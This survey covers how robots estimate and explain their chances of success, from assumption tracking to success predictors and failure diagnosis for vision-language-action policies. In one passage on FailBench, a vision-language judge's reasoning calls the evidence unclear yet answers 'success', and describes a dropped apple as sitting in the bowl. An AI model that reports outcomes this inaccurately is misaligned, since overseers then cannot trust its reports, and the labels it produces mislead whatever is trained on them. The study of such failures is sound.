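Checking each trip for surprise would not correct the delivery robot's false belief about the ramp. Success is more likely than failure whether the climbing rate is 0.8 or 0.9, so under either belief a successful climb would be unsurprising and a failed one would trigger a reassessment. An engineer could instead apply the index to the running total of successes. For a robot that believes the rate is 0.8, nine successes in ten climbs give an unremarkable index of 0.43, but 45 in 50 give about 0.05, which is much more surprising.

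### Tracking the planner's assumptions

Another approach is to learn from earlier attempts how wrong the planner tends to be in different conditions. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, call their version assumption-alignment tracking. Every planner relies on assumptions, for example that the camera image is clear, the wheels turn at the expected speed and nothing else in the building moves. When these hold, the planner's own estimate of how long a task will take is usually good. The method monitors the assumptions and learns how to correct the estimate when some of them fail:

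1. Engineers list the planner's assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to test each one. A checker might compare the speed that the robot commands with the speed it measures.
2. The robot attempts the task many times in varied conditions, some of which violate the assumptions. At regular moments it stores the checkers' results, along with a correction factor that shows how much longer the task took than the planner had estimated.
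3. During a new attempt, the robot finds the stored moments that most resemble the present one, and uses their correction factors to adjust the planner's estimate.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, write the prediction as:

predicted total time = time so far + planner's estimate of the time left × correction factor

Suppose the delivery robot has 60 seconds to reach the desk. After 20 seconds, the planner estimates that the robot needs 30 more. The robot finds three similar moments in its records, with correction factors of 1, 1.2 and 2, which predict total times of 50, 56 and 80 seconds. It gives closer matches more weight. If the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the robot's chance of arriving in time is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%.

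Gautam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find its charger in four mazes. They ran 41 trials in each maze and interfered with the robot's camera and wheels. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They stopped any trial that reached 400 seconds, so the slowest trials would have taken longer than the recorded times.

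Cao and colleagues added two tasks. In one, a real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table, sometimes with altered camera settings. In the other, a simulated robot crossed a grid using a plan based on a model that could be wrong. For example, the model might leave out a wall, or give a move a 50% chance of success when the true chance was 70%. The researchers trained the method on models with at most one such error and tested it on models with two. On average, in all three tasks, the robot predicted a much lower chance of success in attempts that went on to fail, and the difference appeared early in the attempt.

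The grid task resembles the delivery robot's problem. One of the checkers used in that task compares the results of the robot's moves with the probabilities in its model, and a similar checker could compare the results of the delivery robot's climbs with the believed rate of 0.8. The delivery robot might then make better forecasts without changing its self-model, because it could use its records of how often it had actually delivered by the ramp. It would first need to climb the ramp often enough to build up those records.

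Israelsen and colleagues object that a complicated robot may rely on a huge number of assumptions. Checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself, and designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. Cao and colleagues left some assumptions unchecked, such as whether the camera was mounted where the software expected it. To cover such gaps, they added checkers that measure progress, such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. A delivery robot that is running late can then lower its forecast even if nobody has written a checker for the cause. Cao and colleagues in turn criticise Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for having no systematic way to identify all the relevant factors and combine them.

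The choice between the methods depends partly on how serious a failure would be. Assumption tracking has to learn from attempts that went badly. That is acceptable for a delivery robot that loses 34 on a failed trip compared with taking route B, but less so for a planetary rover that could fall into a crater. The rover's engineers may have to rely on simulations and put more work into checking the model.

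### Explanations that name a cause

A robot can use the same records to explain a low forecast. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich combine three pieces of information: which assumptions are currently false, the robot's chance of success, and what that chance would be if a particular assumption changed. To find the last, the software switches one checker's result and recalculates the forecast. A delivery robot might say, "The ramp is wet. My chance of delivering the parcel is 60%, but it would be 90% if the ramp were dry."

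Such an explanation contains both the kind of reason people found useful in Wang and colleagues' kitchen study and the kind of figure that improved predictions in Sheidlower and colleagues' study.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that arranged blocks on a table. They trained the forecasting model on 47 trials and tested it on 19. For a pair of cases, one successful and one failed, the model assigned the successful one the higher chance of success about 92% of the time. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 8.6 percentage points on average. In one trial, the robot estimated its chance of success at 5% and reported that it would be 75% if an assumption labelled "setup grippable" held. A few steps later the assumption held, and the forecast rose to about 75%.

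The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on users, who may not understand labels like "setup grippable". The what-if figure shows how the forecast depends on one checker, not necessarily what would happen if somebody fixed the problem. If the ramp in the robot's records was usually wet on cold mornings, when the battery was also weak, the software may attribute some of the battery's effect to the water. Drying the ramp would then help less than the figure indicates.

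### Do confidence reports help people?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested outcome assessments on 155 people online. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. People earned a bonus for each task, which shrank a little with each move they made themselves and which they lost if the task failed.

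Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations, calculated its outcome score with a threshold of 0, and turned the score into a phrase, such as "fair" confidence for scores from −0.25 to 0.25 and "good" or "very good" for higher scores. Some participants saw these reports and others saw randomly chosen ones. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

Teams failed significantly less often with the real reports than without any. They also gave up on more tasks, perhaps because they learned from the reports that a task was hard. People rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave real reports, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). How well the robot drove had a much larger effect on trust.

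Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise a larger study with the doughnut truck. The 255 participants each completed 40 tasks in which they decided whether to send the truck out. Reports of outcome assessment, solver quality or both strongly improved their scores, had a weaker positive effect on trust, and barely changed how long they took to decide.

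It is probably good that performance improved more than trust. A report of low confidence should make people rely on the robot less for that task, so a robot that reports its confidence accurately won't always gain trust. In Conlon and colleagues' 2022 study, people did more of the driving themselves after the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more of it to the robot after a report of "fair" or better.

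But people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. For a delivery robot that estimates its climbing rate at 0.8, the harm would depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 20, it would report "fair" confidence in route A instead of "good", and the participants in this study treated those two reports much the same. With a threshold of 25, it would report "bad" instead of "fair", and many supervisors would then take over on the ramp, although the robot can climb it nine times out of ten.

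## Self-assessment by robots with learned policies

A robot needs a model it can simulate to test a trip in advance, and many newer robots don't have one. They use a neural network, called a vision-language-action model, that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Engineers usually start with a network that already relates pictures to text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

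The network outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, then receives new images and outputs another. In the common design that *FLARE* (2026) describes, the network uses only the current images and keeps no record of what it has just tried. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) distinguishes two families of these networks. In one, the network builds each movement from discrete options, called action tokens, and gives every option a probability. In the other, a separate part of the network produces continuous movements, often by flow matching, which refines random noise in steps.

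An engineer may find a climbing rate of 0.8 or a planning horizon of two steps in a planning robot's software, but not in a vision-language-action model. If the people who recorded the demonstrations avoided the ramp, the delivery robot running such a model will probably take route B too, but its weights contain no labelled climbing rate or risk-aversion coefficient. The length of an action chunk isn't a planning horizon, because the network doesn't compare the consequences of different chunks.

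*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that had to put all the fruit in a basket after the researchers had removed the mangosteen. The robot packed the lemon, then closed its gripper on the air where the mangosteen should have been.

### Why action probabilities are not enough

The probability of an action token measures how typical a movement is of the demonstrations, not how likely the task is to succeed. If 99 out of 100 demonstrators took the ramp, the policy would give the turn towards it a probability of about 0.99, even though one climb in ten fails. If they had split evenly between two corridors that always lead to the desk, each turn would get only 0.5.

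Averaging these probabilities over a run can also hide a problem. According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), a failing robot may look confident at most steps and show only a brief spike of uncertainty as things start to go wrong. Successful runs have uncertain moments too, often during harmless adjustments.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested how well action probabilities identify failures. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The action probabilities of OpenVLA, a widely studied token-based model, scored 0.45.

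### Reading success from internal features

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, leave the policy unchanged and train a small extra network on its internal features, the numbers it computes on the way from images to movements. They assume that a robot is more likely to succeed when its situation resembles those in successful demonstrations. Their method works as follows:

1. At each step, the software averages the policy's features for the images and the instruction, and adds the positions of the arm and gripper.
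2. The extra network scores how unfamiliar this situation is at this stage of the task. An open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the arm has lifted.
3. The software combines the scores so far, for example by averaging them.
4. It converts the result into a probability: P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(slope × score − offset)).

The extra network measures how familiar a situation is, and it is trained on random coin flips. The researchers give every moment in the demonstrations its own random list of +1s and −1s, and train the network to output that list from the features. If a situation occurs only once, the network can reproduce its list, and the average square of its outputs is 1. If the situation occurs four times with four different lists, the best output is their average. The +1s and −1s partly cancel, so the average square falls to about 1/4. After n occurrences it is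 about 1/n, so large outputs indicate an unfamiliar situation. Only the slope and offset require examples of failure, and a small set of labelled runs is enough to fit them.

The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives results for π0.5, a flow-matching policy that succeeded on about 91% of runs. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped similar forecasts and averaged the gap between each group's forecast and its actual success rate.

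| Predictor | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Linear predictor trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

The constant forecast has the lowest calibration error but doesn't distinguish one run from another. The same is true of a delivery robot's forecast if it is 90% before every trip by the ramp.

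VLAConf also works with policies that use tokens. With one version of OpenVLA, it had a Brier score of 0.107 and took 65 milliseconds per estimate. ConfidenceVLA, an earlier method by Zollo and Zemel that averages token probabilities over several wordings of the instruction, scored 0.165 and took 713 milliseconds.

The estimates could help to decide when a robot needs assistance. Without it, π0.5 succeeded on 88.7% of 300 runs. When an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the highest risk scores, the success rate rose to 94.7%. Choosing 9% of runs at random raised it only to 89.7%. But Huang and colleagues selected the riskiest runs from complete recordings, which a robot doesn't have during a run. When the lighting, objects or camera position changed, their estimates remained accurate only after they refitted the slope and offset on labelled runs from the new conditions.

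VLAConf's results on a real arm were weaker. Its Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. These forecasts were no more accurate than always forecasting each task's actual success rate, which would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25, although nobody knows those rates in advance.

Familiarity is also a poor predictor of failures that happen by chance. If the ramp looks the same before successful and failed climbs, the best possible forecast for the delivery robot is a 90% probability of success until its wheels begin to slip.

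### Training the policy's own confidence

Godwin changes the policy itself so that its action probabilities say more about success. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens for each movement, and its confidence is the average probability of the seven chosen tokens. The training compares moments from a successful and a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through each run. It then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce this penalty:

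penalty = [ max(0, 0.2 − confidence in successful run + confidence in failed run) ]²

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.01. It disappears once the successful run's confidence is at least 0.2 higher.

The data came from ten simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. In 100 test runs, the AUROC of the least confident token rose from 0.45 to 0.73. The training may also have reduced task success, since the average success rate over three repetitions of the training fell from 58% to 55%. Godwin suggests, but did not test, that the training may have lowered the probability of some good actions. A delivery robot trained this way could learn to avoid the ramp because some trips end in a fall, even though turning towards the ramp was the right choice on those trips too.

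A simpler method may work just as well. A linear predictor trained on the unchanged policy's features reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that the new training was better. In the 50 validation runs used to choose the settings, the linear predictor scored higher, 0.70 against 0.63. It also can't reduce the success rate, because it doesn't alter the policy.

The new confidence score ranks runs by risk, but it isn't a calibrated probability, so a supervisor couldn't yet use it to weigh the harm of a failure against the effort of helping.

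### Handing over to a stronger model

A robot deciding whether to call for help should consider how slow or expensive the helper is. Suppose a failed delivery carries a penalty of 40, and calling a helper that always succeeds carries a penalty of 8. The robot should call the helper when 40 × (1 − P(success)) is greater than 8, that is, when its own chance of success is below 80%. This rule works only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated.

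Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating World Action Models*, built a system of this kind. A world action model learns to generate movements together with predictions of how the scene will change. Fast-WAM, one of the three models they used, skips the predictions during a task to save time. The researchers added a judgment token to the last stage of Fast-WAM's calculation. The token has access to the features for the images and the planned movements but doesn't affect them, so the robot moves exactly as it did before.

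The only training signal is whether each run succeeded. Because that result comes late, the method trains each prediction towards a weighted average of the final result and later predictions in the same run. With four decision points left, for example, the final result gets 41% of the weight.

A network that has memorised how a scene ends would make its later predictions for that scene too confident. Li and colleagues therefore split the training scenes in half and took the later predictions for each half from a network trained on the other half. This reduced the calibration error from 8.7% to 3.1%.

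They measured these errors in 5,000 runs on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They set the alarm to go off in 15% of successful runs, and it missed 13.8% of failures. SAFE, an earlier detector by Gu and colleagues that also uses internal features, missed 33.6% and had a calibration error of 16.4%. The new estimate takes 1.6 milliseconds.

When the predicted chance of success drops below a threshold, an agent built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra takes over. It locates the objects with a depth camera and uses skills such as grasping and placing. Fast-WAM gets control back once its estimated chance of success is at least 5 percentage points above the threshold, which helps prevent rapid switching. In one real task, the estimate fell while the robot was holding a brush by the tip of its handle. The agent put the brush down, gripped it nearer the middle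 and returned control.

| Fast-WAM in simulation | Success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.8% | 16.8 s |
| Agent controls 30% of action chunks | 74.5% | 31.4 s |
| Agent does everything | 88.4% | 94.6 s |

Calling the agent at random for 30% of chunks prevented 16% of failures, while using the success estimate to decide when to call it prevented 58%. On a real robot arm, the same system raised the success rate from 44% to 82% over 150 trials.

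The researchers also used the agent's recordings to train a second action network, which takes over when confidence is low. With this network and no agent, Fast-WAM succeeded on 63.4% of simulated runs. The same amount of training data from the agent's complete runs gave only 54.3%, because much of that data covered things the robot could already do. Using the second network all the time lowered success by 24.6 percentage points on tasks that the original policy had mastered.

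The success estimate therefore helped to find where the robot needed more training, but did not identify what was wrong. It would be less useful for failures that happen by chance. A well-calibrated delivery robot would never call for help before climbing the ramp if the threshold were 85%, and would call every time if it were 95%.

### A written self-description

A robot can also keep a written account of its abilities. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) present a text file for language-model agents that control robots by writing code. A program generates the file from the robot's technical description and running software. The file describes the robot's body, sensors and software functions, and marks as unknown anything the program can't establish.

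It also separates what a controller reports from what happens in the world. A report that the gripper has closed successfully means only that the fingers moved as commanded. The robot in the study had no sensor to detect whether it was still holding an object, so the file lists that as unknown. A similar file for the delivery robot could list its climbing rate as unknown after three attempts, which would be safer than storing 0.67 as a fact.

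Guarino and colleagues asked an agent based on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to program a simulated one-armed robot to pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, the agent had a working program after 50.4 minutes. Without the file, it had to work out the robot's limits by trial and error, beginning with 13 failed attempts to calculate arm positions, and it still hadn't achieved a verified grasp when it reached the 110-minute limit.

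With the file, only 4 of the robot's 10 grasp attempts succeeded, against none of 19 without it, so the robot was still unreliable. The agent then took another 94.5 minutes to adapt its program to move a cube across a table, with 34 reported failures of individual steps. The researchers ran each condition only once. Both tasks were possible, so the study doesn't show whether the file helps an agent to recognise a task it can't do. The study also gives no probabilities that could be checked for calibration.

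### Who decides whether the robot succeeded?

Training a success predictor requires examples labelled as successes or failures. A simulator can label them automatically, but in the real world somebody has to watch the robot. Developers increasingly use vision-language models for this, which take images and text as input and produce text.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and the images and had to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on fine contact between parts.

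Five of the models were trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they were built from, though two only narrowly. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. In one balanced set of 60 attempts, it correctly identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

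Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best model. The reasoning often described the evidence as unclear, but the model still answered "success". In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as visible in the bowl. The model's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones. Cropping the images to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797, but also turned 160 correct answers into wrong ones.

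Biased labels can make a success predictor inaccurate even if its training works perfectly. Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of successes and 59% of failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If a robot succeeds half the time, the judge will label 68% of its attempts as successes, and a predictor trained on those labels will learn to predict a 68% success rate. The size of this problem for other robots and judges is uncertain, because *FailBench* covers only tabletop arms, not mobile robots, and its 13 models don't include GPT-6 Astra.

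### From predicting failure to diagnosing it

A supervisor can use a calibrated success probability to decide whether to stop the robot or send help, but it doesn't show why the robot is likely to fail. A fitted limitation helps an engineer decide what to investigate and perhaps correct. For example, she might find that the robot behaves as if it could climb only 80% of the time, although she couldn't use this to predict whether the next climb will succeed.

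The right response to a failure often depends on its cause. *ForkCast* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can't complete a grasp. If something hides the object, moving the camera may help, but if the object has moved, the robot needs to adjust its arm. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who could predict a policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably prevented them.

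A warning can also come too late. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated the point of no return in simulated runs of OpenVLA by restarting the robot from saved moments and checking how often it could still succeed. Before that point, their failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.71. When the alarm was set to go off at a 50% predicted risk of failure, it caught 88% of failures in time but also gave false alarms in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold to 90% reduced false alarms to 14%, but the alarm then caught only 33% of failures in time.

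Rogers and colleagues looked for causes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the policy's internal numbers into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, so each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and the feature was typically active when the gripper stayed almost still near its target. They treat such patterns only as candidate causes. The feature may be active because the robot is already stuck.

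*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses the same features to raise alarms and to explain them. The method starts with a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close", and names a feature after a concept only if the concept is nearly always true when the feature is active. The risk score is a weighted sum, so the software can calculate how much each named feature contributed to an alarm. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. If the feature for closing is active and the one for being near the bowl isn't, the software attributes the failure to a decision to close too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl.

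On π0.5, these features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991. To check that they affect behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues forced single features in OpenVLA to stay active. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the robot then moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. This is good evidence that the features influence movement, but it doesn't prove that a particular feature caused a particular failure. The method also can't identify causes missing from its list, and it doesn't offer a way to recover.

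Other researchers diagnose failures from outside the system. *PACE-Bench* (2026) records the first stage that the robot failed to complete in a task, such as reaching the object or grasping it. This method left 14.5% to 25.7% of failures unclassified, depending on the policy. The incomplete stage also shows only where a task broke down, not why. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to identifying the cause for agents that navigate by following instructions. It checks their perception, memory, planning and decisions separately, then looks for the earliest error that led to the failure.

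*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to a policy's weights and measures how much the resulting movements disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the policy had too little training data for the situation. More data could fix that, but it would not remove random variation in the task.

Correcting a learned policy may require changing its training data. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. If the delivery robot avoids the ramp, this method could lead an engineer to a few demonstrators who always took the long corridor. The robot has no stored climbing rate for her to correct, but she could remove their recordings or add others.

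These methods attribute failures to stages, abilities, internal features or demonstrations. They don't estimate a planning horizon or a risk-aversion coefficient, so an engineer who suspects one of those limits still has to set up test trips. Learned policies can also have several faults at once. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) studied robots that use tools with two arms and found that some failures had two causes, and that correcting only one did not fix them.
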